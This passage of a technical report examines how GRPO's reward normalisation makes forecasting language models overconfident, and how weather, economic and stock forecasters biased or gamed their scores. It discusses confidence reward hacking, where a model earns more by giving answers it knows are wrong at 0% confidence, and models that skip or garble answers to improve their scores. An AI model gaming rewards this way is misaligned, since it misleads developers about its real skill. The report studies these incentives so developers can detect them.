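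Choosing another proper score does not help. When a score is built from a convex curve G, the slope of the reward at r is (1 − r)G″(r) if the event happens and −rG″(r) if it does not, where G″ measures how sharply the curve bends. The division cancels G″, so every smooth, strictly proper score produces the same distortion when forecasts are closely spaced. Bereket and Leskovec expected the problem to affect strictly proper scores generally but did not prove it.

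A simulation tested the effect of dividing by the spread of rewards under the log score, using groups of 1,000 forecasts and a true probability of 70%. When the forecasts were spread evenly from 1% to 99%, the division did almost no harm, because the spread of rewards was the same for both outcomes. As the forecasts concentrated around 70%, the division began to favour overconfident ones, and this bias was stronger still when the forecasts were already too high. A model may therefore improve early in training and get worse later, when its rollouts start to agree.

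### Questions with more than two answers

Ye and colleagues extend the analysis to questions with any number of possible answers. For large groups, the division replaces the honest probability q of each answer with a target proportional to q/(σ + ε), where σ is the spread of the rollouts' scores if that answer is correct and ε is the tiny constant in the divisor. The target equals the honest probabilities only if σ is the same for every answer.

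The formula does not always produce overconfidence. The target is more extreme than the honest forecast if the likelier answers have smaller spreads. Otherwise, it can be flatter or favour a different answer. Even on a yes-or-no question, the target can be too cautious at first. If the true probability is 70% but the rollouts cluster near 30%, the small-spread target is 50%. It exceeds 70% only later, as the forecasts rise.

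The effect can be stranger when a question has three possible answers. Suppose the honest chances of three election candidates are 50%, 30% and 20%. The rollouts centre on those numbers and disagree mainly about how to divide 80% between the first two candidates. If the third candidate wins, all the rollouts get similar Brier scores, so the divisor is small and that outcome gets a large weight. The formula then gives the third candidate a target of up to 53%.

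The proof gives the direction of a single update when all rollouts have read the same evidence. In AlphaBet's training, rollouts on the same question run different searches and may read different articles. The proof therefore shows that the incentive is wrong, but not where a full training run will end.

### What happened in trained models

Three groups of researchers have compared GRPO with and without the division.

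| Experiment | Reward | Measure | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bereket and Leskovec, synthetic data | Log score | Calibration error | 0.239 | 0.002 |
| Bereket and Leskovec, gene experiments | Log score | Calibration error | 0.292 | 0.036 |
| Turtel and colleagues, Polymarket | Brier score | Forecasts in the 0–10% or 90–100% range | 39.3% | 7.9% |
| Ye and colleagues, Polymarket | Brier score | Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
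| Ye and colleagues, Polymarket | Log score | Brier score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

In their first experiment, Bereket and Leskovec generated 10,000 questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own randomly chosen probability of yes, so the right forecasts were known. The model was only a table of adjustable numbers that picked a forecast between 1% and 99% for each category. With the division, it ended up forecasting 1% for every category with a true probability below 50% and 99% for every category above 50%, as the small-spread calculation predicts. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, such a forecaster has an average calibration error of about 0.24, almost exactly the figure they measured.

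The second experiment used a real language model, Qwen3-4B, and real biological data. Biologists had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down individual genes in human cells and measured how the activity of other genes changed. The model had to forecast whether turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. Bereket and Leskovec tested it on genes it had not seen in training and again found that the model trained with the division was extremely overconfident.

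The division hardly changed accuracy at a 50% threshold in either experiment. Accuracy was 75% with and without the division on the synthetic data, and 67% compared with 68% on the gene data. The division pushes forecasts away from 50% but mostly leaves them on the correct side of it, so a developer who checks only accuracy could easily miss the damage.

A careful developer would get somewhat better results from GRPO with the division than the gene comparison shows. Bereket and Leskovec tested the GRPO model at the stage of training where the other methods performed best, because they wanted to see where it would end up. Its score on validation questions had begun to fall much earlier. Stopping early would have limited the damage, but also what the model could learn.

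Turtel and colleagues saw the same tendency on real forecasting questions. One question was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press appearance with Emmanuel Macron. The model trained with the division described this as extremely unlikely and gave it a probability of 0.000. On another question, it gave a probability of 1, although its output included the caveat that it might be missing something. The shares in the table come from the final journal version of the paper.

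Those shares are weaker evidence than a calibration error, because many Polymarket questions warrant extreme forecasts. A model that puts only 7.9% of its forecasts in the outer ranges could be underconfident. The forecasts of exactly 0 and 1 are harder to justify, however. A later run without the division produced a well-calibrated model. After training on about 110,000 questions, that model had a calibration error of 0.054, compared with 0.089 for the untrained model.

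Ye and colleagues provide the closest comparison for forecasting. They trained GLM-4.5-Air four times, with and without the division for each of two rewards, the Brier score and the log score. They kept all other settings the same within each pair. Each trained model made 3,188 forecasts. The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.731 on the same test set, and training with the division made the forecasts worse. With the log-score reward, the model trained with the division did slightly worse than 0.771, the Brier score for giving every answer the same probability.

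Part of the gap under the Brier reward came from unusable answers. The model trained with the division produced 121 of them, and the model trained without it produced 3. But the gap remained when Ye and colleagues counted only questions that both models had answered properly. Most of it came from poor calibration, because the forecasts in these runs were too extreme. The difference in accuracy could have been due to chance (p = 0.099 under the Brier reward and 0.114 under the log-score reward). Each of the four settings had only one training run, so the statistical tests do not measure how much the results would vary between runs.

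Removing the division is the best-tested fix and requires only a small change to the code. Bereket and Leskovec also tested two algorithms that never divide by the spread. RLOO compares each rollout with the average of the others, and PPO compares it with a learned estimate of the expected reward. Both had calibration errors of 0.005 or less on the synthetic data and 0.04 or less on the gene data. ReMax, which Turtel and colleagues preferred, avoids the division in the same way as PPO.

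### An experiment that blamed luck

The division may also have misled researchers about whether models can learn from noisy outcomes at all. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested this with school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. In one condition, Levy rewarded a small model more the closer its answer was to the correct number. In another, Levy treated the correct number as a percentage chance, used it to draw a random outcome of 0 or 100, and rewarded the model for a low squared error against that outcome. The correct number still earned the highest reward on average, because squared error is a proper score.

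The model gave the correct number about 75% of the time after training on the true answers, but only about 65% after training on the random outcomes, which was below the roughly 67.5% reached by a model rewarded only for using the right format. Levy concluded that training on random outcomes was usually harmful and used current Polymarket prices as the target in the main experiments.

But Levy's version of GRPO included the division. On a problem whose answer was 70, it would have pushed the model towards 100 even if the model was already answering 70. Some of the harm could therefore have come from the algorithm rather than from luck. This made the comparison unfair to outcome-based training, because training on the true answers or on market prices avoids the problem. The reward then contains no random outcome, so the division cannot favour one outcome over another.

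In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets keeping the division and says that this weakens the thesis's results on outcome-based training. One of those results does not fit the simple account of overconfidence, because models trained on resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus ended up forecasting 50% for every question. Levy attributed this to noise, but the thesis does not repeat the training without the division, so the cause remains uncertain.

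### Gibberish and language switching

After Turtel and colleagues removed the division from GRPO, their model produced more sensible probabilities, but some of its reasoning switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence, and some broke off mid-word. The reward depended only on the final number, so the model could write incomprehensible reasoning without penalty as long as the number was readable and the forecast was good.

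Many developers discourage such drift with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. Turtel and colleagues used one, but they regularly replaced the reference with the current model, so the penalty slowed the drift without limiting how far it could eventually go. A fixed reference would set a firmer limit, but it would also hold the forecasts close to those of the untrained model.

They then added extra checks on the text, called guardrails. An automatic scorer estimated how much of each response was gibberish or out-of-place foreign text and reduced the reward accordingly. It also subtracted a fixed amount if the response lacked an explanation of the forecast, and could add a bonus for a good one. Gibberish became less common, though some broken sentences remained, and 13.1% of forecasts fell in the outer ranges.

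Turtel and colleagues introduced the guardrails together with 100,000 additional training questions, so their results don't isolate the effect of the guardrails. The bonus also carries a risk that the penalties do not. If the scorer gave higher scores to explanations that sounded confident, the bonus would reward exaggerated forecasts, and the total reward would no longer be proper.

### Large groups and extreme rewards

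Larger groups of rollouts are more likely to contain stray forecasts. Suppose a model answers 0% in one rollout in 50 and 100% in another one in 50, whatever the question. A group of four contains both extremes about 0.5% of the time, but a group of 32 contains both about 22% of the time. One of the two then gets the best possible score whatever happens, and the update reinforces the reasoning behind that forecast.

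Without the division, this adds noise but does not favour extreme forecasts on average, because the score is still proper. A model that rarely produces stray forecasts should have little trouble with large groups. Levy noticed little difference between groups of 16 and 32, but the larger groups also had longer background summaries, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of group size.

Log-score rewards cause a similar problem because a few confident mistakes can dominate an update. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes this in agents that interpret images and choose among four actions. Their reward was the log of the probability they gave to the correct action, relative to random guessing. The reward was about 1.4 when they gave that action 99.9% and about −5.5 when they gave it 0.1%, and the large penalties made training unstable.

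The division would shrink such penalties, which is one reason to include it. Developers who remove it need another way to control extreme rewards. The Brier score is bounded, and Turtel and colleagues note that this makes training without the division much safer.

Limiting the range of forecasts can also make the log score usable. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 questions about news events, using five strictly proper scores without division. They raised forecasts below 0.1% to 0.1% and lowered those above 99.9% to 99.9%, so a valid forecast could get a log score no worse than about −6.9. These limits apply whatever the outcome, so they do not reward false certainty.

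On 965 new questions, calibration error was 0.043 for the model trained on the log score, 0.057 for the model trained on the Brier score, and 0.110 for the untrained model. The two trained models had almost identical Brier scores, 0.1653 with log-score training and 0.1648 with Brier-score training. The log score can therefore work for training, but Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues did not test it without rounding, so their results don't show how much the rounding helped.

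The weakest result came from a score that puts most of its weight on errors near 50%. It left a calibration error of 0.095, only a little better than no training. All five scores have the same best answer, but they differ in how strongly they correct a forecast that is slightly wrong, and a training run of 200 steps may end before weak corrections have much effect. The main comparison used one training run per score. When the log-score and Brier-score runs were repeated, small differences in overall performance changed from run to run.

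### Is an algorithmic bias reward hacking?

The overconfidence caused by the division differs from reward hacking because the reward goes down instead of up, though both make the forecasts less useful. In the gene experiment, the validation reward started to fall early in training. When Ye and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score with the division, its Brier score ended worse than it started.

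The problem is more accurately called an optimisation bias than reward hacking, meaning that the updates do not point towards higher reward. GRPO's updates use the advantage after division, but that number is not the real reward because it cannot measure success over time. The advantages in every group add up to zero, so their average is the same for an excellent model and a terrible one. The gibberish is not reward hacking either unless it helped the model earn more reward, which Turtel and colleagues do not show.

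A fault in the reward formula itself can produce reward hacking. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) study models that answer a question and state how confident they are. Under some reward formulas, a model gets a higher reward for an answer that is sure to be wrong, because it can state a confidence of zero and get a perfect confidence score. They call this "confidence reward hacking" and found it in experiments on reading and mathematics questions.

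*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) explains that a reward has this fault if it adds 1 for a correct answer to the log score of the stated confidence. A model that gives an answer it knows to be wrong, with a confidence of 0%, gets a total of 0. An honest attempt with a 50% chance of being right gets −0.19 on average, and an attempt does better than a deliberately wrong answer only if its chance of being right is above about 65%. If the Brier score replaces the log score, an honest attempt with chance p gets p² on average, so an answer that is more likely to be right always has a higher average reward. Tan and colleagues show that this protection disappears if the Brier score counts for more than the bonus for a correct answer.

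A developer can detect the bias from GRPO's division by tracking the original, undivided score on new questions, because that score gets worse as the forecasts become more extreme. This check can miss confidence reward hacking, since the total reward may rise while the answers get worse, so developers need to measure the accuracy of the answers separately.

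## What have professional forecasters done when they were scored?

Professional forecasters were scored long before language models were, and they often published forecasts that differed from the best available estimate. Some misstated their beliefs to get a better score, a better job or more attention. Others made honest mistakes, or biased their forecasts toward the error that would do their readers less harm. All of these can produce the same bias, so bias alone does not show that a forecaster was gaming the evaluation.

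### Finley's tornado forecasts

From March to May 1884, J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, forecast twice a day whether conditions favoured tornadoes in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. He reported success rates above 95%. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, combines the results:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
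| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right in 2,708 of 2,803 forecasts, or 96.6% of the time. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley's 100 tornado forecasts had lowered his score because 72 of them were wrong.

So Finley probably wasn't gaming the score deliberately, because a forecaster who cared only about the percentage would have stopped predicting tornadoes. He mistakenly chose a measure that gave him no credit for the difficult part of his work.

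Finley's forecasts did contain useful information. A tornado occurred in 28% of the cases where he predicted one and in 0.9% of the others. If he had known these frequencies and stated them as probabilities, his average Brier score would have been 0.0153. Lower scores are better, and he would have scored 0.0179 by always stating the overall frequency of 1.8% and 0.0182 by always stating 0%.

Gilbert and the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed replacements within months. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley predicted (55%) and subtracted the share of tornado-free cases in which he raised a false alarm (2.6%). Finley scored 0.523 on this measure, and a forecaster who never predicts a tornado scores 0.

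Under Peirce's measure, each correctly predicted tornado adds 1/51 to the score and each false alarm subtracts only 1/2,752, so predicting a tornado raises the expected score whenever its chance is above 1.8%. Under percentage correct, the chance must be above 50%. A forecaster who wanted the best score would therefore issue almost no warnings under percentage correct and a great many under Peirce's measure, with the same beliefs about the weather.

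The right probability threshold for issuing a warning depends on how much harm missed events and false alarms do. Nichols argued in 1890 that a small probability could justify a tornado warning even if it would not justify an ordinary weather forecast. When 28% of tornado warnings are correct, as Finley's were, a warning is worth issuing if the benefit of being warned about a real tornado is more than 2.6 times the harm from a false alarm. A forecaster who issues many false alarms may therefore be using a sensible threshold.

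Finley's critics also found that his score depended heavily on how they counted. Curtis applied two of Gilbert's measures to the tornado forecasts for June 1885 and got 0.21 and 0.14. Counting neighbouring districts as well raised the 0.21 to 0.40. Hazen gave partial credit according to a tornado's distance from the centre of the district and got 49% for the same month.

Curtis concluded that the fixed districts were unsuitable and proposed a single warning area, perhaps 400 by 600 miles, that forecasters would move each day. He expected this to raise the success rate enough to justify publishing tornado forecasts. He also saw that a larger area would contain more of the tornadoes but might alarm too many people for each person it helped.

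### What meteorologists mean by hedging

Meteorologists use "hedging" more broadly than its everyday sense of being cautious. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) take their definition from a 1967 paper by Murphy and Epstein, in which a forecaster hedges by stating any probability other than the one they believe. Someone who believes 70% therefore hedges by saying either 50% or 100%. Hedging benefits the forecaster if it improves the expected score, which it cannot do under a proper score.

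This definition of hedging depends on the forecaster's belief, which nobody else can observe. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes between a forecast's agreement with the forecaster's judgement, its agreement with the weather, and its benefit to users. A hedged forecast may happen to be accurate, and an honest one may be inaccurate because the forecaster was badly informed. Verification records measure agreement with the weather, so showing that a forecaster hedged also requires evidence of what the forecaster believed.

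### Rain on The Weather Channel

The US National Weather Service began giving the public rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, according to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984). Private companies later published their own. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 169,163 forecasts, collected from the channel's website over 14 months, with rainfall at 42 places.

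The Weather Channel greatly overstated low chances of rain. It forecast a 20% chance of rain later the same day 4,930 times, and rain fell in only 5.5% of those cases. Its forecasts between 40% and 90% for the next few days were well calibrated.

Bickel and Kim suggest that this came from the software the forecasters used. Forecasters did not edit the probabilities directly. They changed a description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program made the smallest changes to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. The program counted any probability up to 29% as dry, and seems to have treated all such probabilities as almost interchangeable. A wish to avoid complaints could also explain the pattern, since viewers who get wet after hearing that rain was unlikely may be angrier than viewers who carry an umbrella for nothing.

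*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) later examined almost 13 million forecasts for 734 weather stations, this time including the National Weather Service. The table compares average forecasts with the frequency of rain from April to September, when The Weather Channel's earlier bias had been largest. Its first two rows come from the 2008 study and the others from the 2011 study.

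| Forecaster and lead time | Average forecast | Frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|
| Weather Channel, same day, 2005 | 26.2% | 17.6% |
| Weather Channel, 1 day ahead, 2005 | 26.2% | 19.8% |
| Weather Channel, 1 day ahead, 2009–2010 | 22.5% | 21.8% |
| Weather Channel, 3 days ahead, 2009–2010 | 19.2% | 21.8% |
| Weather Channel, 8 days ahead, 2009–2010 | 24.9% | 22.1% |
| National Weather Service, 1 day ahead, 2009–2010 | 18.9% | 22.0% |
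| National Weather Service, 3 days ahead, 2009–2010 | 15.8% | 21.9% |

The Weather Channel's one-day-ahead forecasts had almost lost their bias towards rain by 2009–2010, and its three-day-ahead forecasts predicted too little rain. A general policy of exaggerating rain to protect viewers would not produce this pattern. But the 2011 study left out same-day forecasts, so it did not retest the most striking result from 2008.

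The National Weather Service underestimated the chance of rain at every lead time in the table, but some of this apparent bias comes from how its website displayed forecasts. The website did not show a 0% chance and usually did not show 10% either. Bickel and colleagues counted a blank as 0%, as they expected most readers would, so they scored some 10% forecasts as 0%.

The Weather Channel did have one deliberate policy of avoiding 50% forecasts. In the 2008 data, it forecast a 60% chance of rain eight days ahead 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. Bickel and colleagues report that the company thought viewers would take 50% to mean that the forecasters did not know. In fact, 50% is a strong forecast because it is more than double the usual frequency of rain.

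This policy made the forecasts less accurate. In the 2008 data, the eight-day forecasts had a Brier score 12% worse than always stating the average frequency of rain, although the forecasts had other faults too. The company deliberately published numbers that it thought viewers would understand better, so it was not gaming an accuracy score.

Concern for viewers is also a weak reason to inflate a probability. As long as the stated probability is accurate, viewers who hate getting wet can take an umbrella at a lower probability than others do. Raising every 5% to 20% builds one guess about viewers' preferences into a number they all use. Finley had to choose a threshold because he gave yes-or-no forecasts, but a forecaster who states probabilities can leave that choice to the user.

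### Pressures inside weather offices

Forecasters also respond to colleagues. For *Authors of the Storm* (2007), the sociologist Gary Alan Fine observed and interviewed forecasters at the Storm Prediction Center in Oklahoma, the National Weather Service in Washington and several local offices in the Midwest. According to the publisher's description, social and cultural factors inside local offices often shape forecasts as much as approaching clouds do.

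*Masters of Uncertainty*, another observational study of forecasters, describes one such case. Shortly before a deadline, a neighbouring office asked a forecaster called Norm to change his predicted cloud cover so that the two offices' forecasts would agree better. Norm replied that he could do it but did not think it would happen. He then raised the cloud cover to 40% for 7 a.m. and joked to the observer about the quality of the meteorology.

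Norm hedged in Murphy and Epstein's sense, because he published a forecast he did not believe. But he did it to keep the forecast from changing abruptly at the boundary between two offices, and he had no reason to expect a better score. Someone with only the verification record would mistake this for an ordinary error.

### Economists who are paid for publicity

Economic forecasters often work for banks and consultancies, where a forecast can also serve as advertising. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models a market with two kinds of customers. Regular customers follow each forecaster's record closely, while occasional customers go to whoever was most accurate last time. All the forecasters in the model have the same information and agree on the probability of every outcome.

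A simplified example shows why they still publish different numbers. Suppose growth has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 25% chance of being 1% and a 25% chance of being 3%. Twenty forecasters compete for the occasional users, and those who are exactly right share them equally. If all twenty say 2%, each can expect 2.5% of the users. A forecaster who switches to 3% can expect 25%, because they would get all the users if growth were 3%.

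Others then have a reason to switch too, until ten forecasters say 2%, five say 1% and five say 3%. Each now expects 5% of the business, and nobody would gain by switching. The published forecasts have the same spread as the probabilities, so an outsider might conclude that the twenty economists disagree, even though they all believe the same thing.

Laster and colleagues compared their model with twenty years of US growth forecasts from the Blue Chip Economic Indicators survey. The average forecast was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly departed far from it. As the model predicted, the departures were largest in industries where forecasters gained most from publicity. This supports a strategic explanation, but employers that want publicity might also hire people with unusual views.

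### When reputation pulls the other way

A forecaster can also benefit from staying close to the consensus. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) brings together a model of reputation and a model of contests that Ottaviani and Sørensen developed earlier. In the reputation model, clients try to judge how good a forecaster's private information is.

Suppose the public expects growth of 2% and an economist's own research points to 4%. If both sources are equally reliable, the best estimate is 3%. Clients who assume the economist is honest can infer from a published forecast of 3% that the research pointed to 4%. They will later judge the research by how close growth came to 4%.

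But the economist expects growth of 3%, and would look better informed if clients believed the private research had also indicated 3%. If the economist publishes 2.5%, clients who assume the forecast is honest will believe this. The economist therefore has a reason to move the forecast towards the consensus, even though 3% is the most accurate forecast available.

Clients who understand this will stop taking the forecast at face value. In the resulting equilibrium, the economist can credibly tell them whether the research points above or below the consensus, but not by how much. The forecasts are no longer shaded towards the consensus on average, though they contain less information than the economist has.

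In the contest model, the most accurate forecasters share a prize, so their payoff depends on how many others make the same forecast. Contestants face more competition near the consensus, so they exaggerate the ways their own research differs from others'. With the numbers above, a contestant in a very large contest would forecast 3.24% instead of 3%.

Marinovic and colleagues model the pressures of reputation and the contest together and find that forecasts are too cautious when reputation matters more and too bold when the contest does. Honest forecasting is best for the forecaster only if the two pressures balance exactly. These mathematical results assume that forecasters calculate their interests correctly, and real forecasters may not.

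Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the reputation model in a laboratory. As the model predicts, participants reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain and when the people judging them expected honesty. But the experiment also found two patterns that the model does not predict, so it explains people's behavior only partly at best.

### Stock analysts and their careers

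Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings, and their employers can check these forecasts against the published accounts. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts and, even when accuracy was the same, over forecasts that departed from the consensus. A new analyst therefore has a reason to stay near the consensus.

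Employers also rewarded optimism. Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus tended to have better careers. Accuracy mattered less, and optimism more, during the stock market mania of the time and when the analyst's firm had underwritten shares of the company being covered (helped sell them to investors). Rewarding optimism serves the employer's business at the expense of investors who take the forecasts literally.

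Financial analysts compete for places on an annual "All-star" list and for standing within their own firms, and this competition affects their forecasts. Yin and Zhang, in *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, used data from 1991 to 2007 and found that analysts who were behind partway through a contest were more likely than those ahead to make bolder forecasts afterwards. The effect was stronger when less time remained and among inexperienced analysts. This is some of the better evidence that people adjust their forecasts to the competition, because a general taste for boldness would not explain why analysts became bolder after a poor start.

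Some biased forecasts may be useful to investors. *Analyst Forecast Consistency* presents evidence that analysts deliberately forecast too low to make their errors more consistent, even though this makes them somewhat less accurate as measured. Suppose one analyst's forecasts are always 3 cents too low and another's are 2 cents off, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The second analyst has the smaller average error, but an investor who knows the first analyst's habit can add 3 cents and get the exact answer. Analysts benefited more from consistency and low forecasts where professional investors were more prominent, which makes sense if those investors are better at making such corrections.

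### Bias without strategy

Unequal costs of error can explain some of the bias that economists have attributed to strategy. If underestimating demand costs a company three times as much as overestimating it by the same amount, the most useful single forecast is the level that demand has a 25% chance of exceeding. A good forecaster's predictions will then usually be too high. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* shows that standard tests of forecasters' rationality have little power to distinguish irrational forecasts from rational ones made when errors have unequal costs.

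Honest mistakes can also resemble strategy. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017) found that individual professional forecasters typically overreact to their own news about the economy, which makes their forecasts too extreme, as a contest would. The paper explains this with a model of how people form beliefs that doesn't require prizes or publicity, so on this account the forecasters believe what they publish.

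Researchers may also find bias that was never stable. Eva and Winkler argue that a real bias should let an observer predict forecasters' errors in data that was not used to find it. Many of the patterns reported by other economists fail this test and could not have helped anyone improve the forecasts at the time. A tendency for interest rate forecasts to err in the same direction on average did pass this test.

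Marinovic and colleagues discuss a more direct test of whether forecasters are being strategic, which is to compare the forecasts they publish under their own names with those in anonymous surveys. Anonymous forecasts can't earn publicity or a reputation, whereas honest mistakes should appear in both kinds of forecast. But people may put less effort into anonymous answers, so a difference between the two wouldn't prove strategy.

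### Has scoring made forecasters better calibrated?

The main evidence that professionals can forecast well when they are scored comes from weather forecasting. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) reviewed working and experimental programmes in the United States and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature. Bickel and Kim quote an overall result from that work, that Weather Service forecasts had a Brier score about 31% better than always stating the average frequency of rain.

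Human judgement also seems to have helped at The Weather Channel. Staff rarely changed forecasts for more than six days ahead, and accuracy fell sharply after that point in both studies. Bickel and Kim conclude that the forecasters added considerable skill but also introduced the bias in the low probabilities. A forecaster who knows little can still be well calibrated by stating the average frequency of rain, so the difficulty of predicting rain further ahead does not explain the poor calibration.

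This evidence doesn't show that scoring caused the good calibration. Weather forecasters make thousands of forecasts and see each result within days, so they might have learned from experience without being scored. Separating the two effects would require comparing them with similar forecasters who saw the same weather outcomes but received no scores.

Good calibration does not require knowing the average frequency. Marinovic and colleagues describe a 1998 proof by Foster and Vohra that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can become almost perfectly calibrated over a long enough run by choosing probabilities at random in a suitably complicated way. The weather forecasters' calibration is more impressive because their forecasts also did better than always forecasting the average frequency.

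### What carries over to a trained model

Selection is the part of this history most relevant to language models. If employers dismiss analysts who make bold forecasts, the remaining forecasts will move closer to the consensus even if no analyst deliberately changes a number. Sempere and Lawsen suggested that a similar process could operate under Good Judgment Open's flawed scoring rule. Reinforcement learning is also a form of selection, and it doesn't require a forecaster who understands the incentive.

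A bad measure could do more harm in training than it did in Finley's case. Finley kept predicting tornadoes although this lowered his percentage of correct forecasts, presumably because he wanted to warn people. A model trained only on the percentage of correct yes-or-no forecasts would get the highest expected reward by answering no whenever an event had a chance below 50%, and it would get no separate reward for warning about a tornado. This follows from the arithmetic of the score, not from observations of a trained model.

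Human forecasters' bias is weak evidence that a model trained on a proper score will shade its forecasts towards the consensus or exaggerate them, because careers, reputation and fear of blame do not carry over directly. A model trained on its own Brier score is not penalised for disagreeing with the consensus or rewarded for fame. GRPO compares rollouts, but this does not create a contest between them as long as it only subtracts the group's average reward.

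Developers could bring these pressures back through the reward. If they rewarded only the best rollout in each group, they would recreate the economists' contest. If they added a bonus from a language model that judged how well informed each forecast looked, the reward might favour staying near the market price, much as clients' judgements do in the reputation model. Both predictions come from models of human forecasters, not from experiments on trained language models.

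A model can also pick up human bias from the weather forecasts, growth forecasts and earnings estimates it reads in news articles and search results. A model that copied The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts of 20% in 2005 would have had an average Brier score 0.021 worse on those forecasts than one that had learned to report 5.5%. Training on outcomes rewards this correction, but the right correction can change, as it did when the bias in The Weather Channel's one-day-ahead forecasts almost disappeared.

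## What can be gained from how questions are chosen or skipped?

A forecaster's average score depends on which questions are included. People on forecasting platforms can improve theirs by skipping uncertain questions, and a language model can do the same if its developers let it decline to answer. If developers choose the questions after learning the outcomes, a model can also earn reward by picking up the pattern in their choices.

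### Why skipping uncertain questions improves an average

Good Judgment Open and similar platforms let people choose which questions to forecast. Sempere and Lawsen prove that someone who wants a good average Brier score on such a platform should avoid uncertain questions, even when they know the true probabilities.

An honest forecast of an event with probability q has an expected Brier score (lower is better) of q(1 − q), which comes entirely from the uncertainty of the event. This is 0 when q is 0% or 100%, and it rises to 0.25 at 50%. If a forecaster's current average is p(1 − p), with p below 50%, then any event with q between p and 1 − p has a higher expected score, so answering it is expected to make the average worse. A forecaster with an average of 0.16, which is 0.2 × 0.8, should skip every event with a probability between 20% and 80%.

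Within that range, any forecast between 40% and 60% makes the average worse however the question resolves, because it misses the outcome by more than 0.4 and so scores worse than 0.4², or 0.16.

Some competitions compare each forecaster with the crowd, which affects which questions are worth skipping. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows it will not happen. A forecast of 0% would beat the crowd's score by only 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by at least 0.05 on average, so this forecast would worsen their average even though it corrects the crowd.

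Adding up the relative scores instead of averaging them reverses the incentive. A forecaster who knows nothing about a question should then answer it by copying the crowd's average. If two other people say 20% and 60%, their Brier scores average 0.40 if the event happens and 0.20 if it does not. Copying their average of 40% scores 0.36 or 0.16, which is 0.04 better in both cases. Metaculus also rewarded answering many questions in 2021. One of the two authors, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, estimated that a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months by thoughtlessly copying the community's median.

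Reinforcement learning does not normally give a model a reason to skip questions. Its developers choose the questions, and GRPO compares each rollout only with others on the same question, so a hard question doesn't put any rollout at a disadvantage. The incentive appears when the model can decline to answer, or when developers leave unanswered questions out of a test average. Suppose half the test questions have a probability of 10% and the other half 50%. A forecaster who answers all of them honestly averages a Brier score of 0.17, but one who leaves the 50% questions unanswered averages 0.09.

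### The price of a pass

Suppose a developer gives a fixed reward for passing on a yes-or-no question. An honest forecast of p earns −p(1 − p) on average, so a model earns more by passing whenever the fixed reward is greater than −p(1 − p).

| Reward for passing | Probabilities at which passing beats an honest forecast |
|---|---|
| −0.05 | About 5% to 95% |
| −0.1 | About 11% to 89% |
| −0.2 | About 28% to 72% |
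| −0.25 | None (a tie at 50%) |
| −1 | None |

Scoring a pass at −0.1 gives a model a reason to skip most questions that people would want to ask.

Models also fail to answer by accident, for example by leaving out the probability. Turtel and colleagues gave unreadable answers a reward of −1 in training, the same as for a completely confident wrong forecast. In testing, they were more lenient and gave such answers a Brier score of 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50%.

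The strict rule gives the model no reason to skip a question, but it makes some updates depend mostly on formatting. Suppose an event does not happen, three rollouts give it probabilities of 10%, 20% and 30%, and a fourth is unreadable. Under the strict rule, the readable forecasts score 0.275, 0.245 and 0.195 better than the group's average. The update strongly reinforces all three, and the differences between them are small by comparison. Under the soft rule, they score 0.088, 0.058 and 0.008 better than average, so the update separates good forecasts from mediocre ones more clearly.

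However, the soft rule is safe only for a well-calibrated forecaster. A model that says 90% about events that happen half the time has an average Brier score of 0.41 on them, and would do better by giving unreadable answers. In training, this could teach an overconfident model to stop answering before it learns to make less extreme forecasts. In testing, it could overstate the skill of a model that happens to give unreadable answers to the questions it would have got badly wrong.

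### When a model stops answering altogether

Developers of question-answering models sometimes give +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of λ for a wrong answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) calculates that answering then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 99% for a penalty of 100. *TIAR* (2026) points out that a penalty of 1 fixes the threshold at 50% however hard the questions are.

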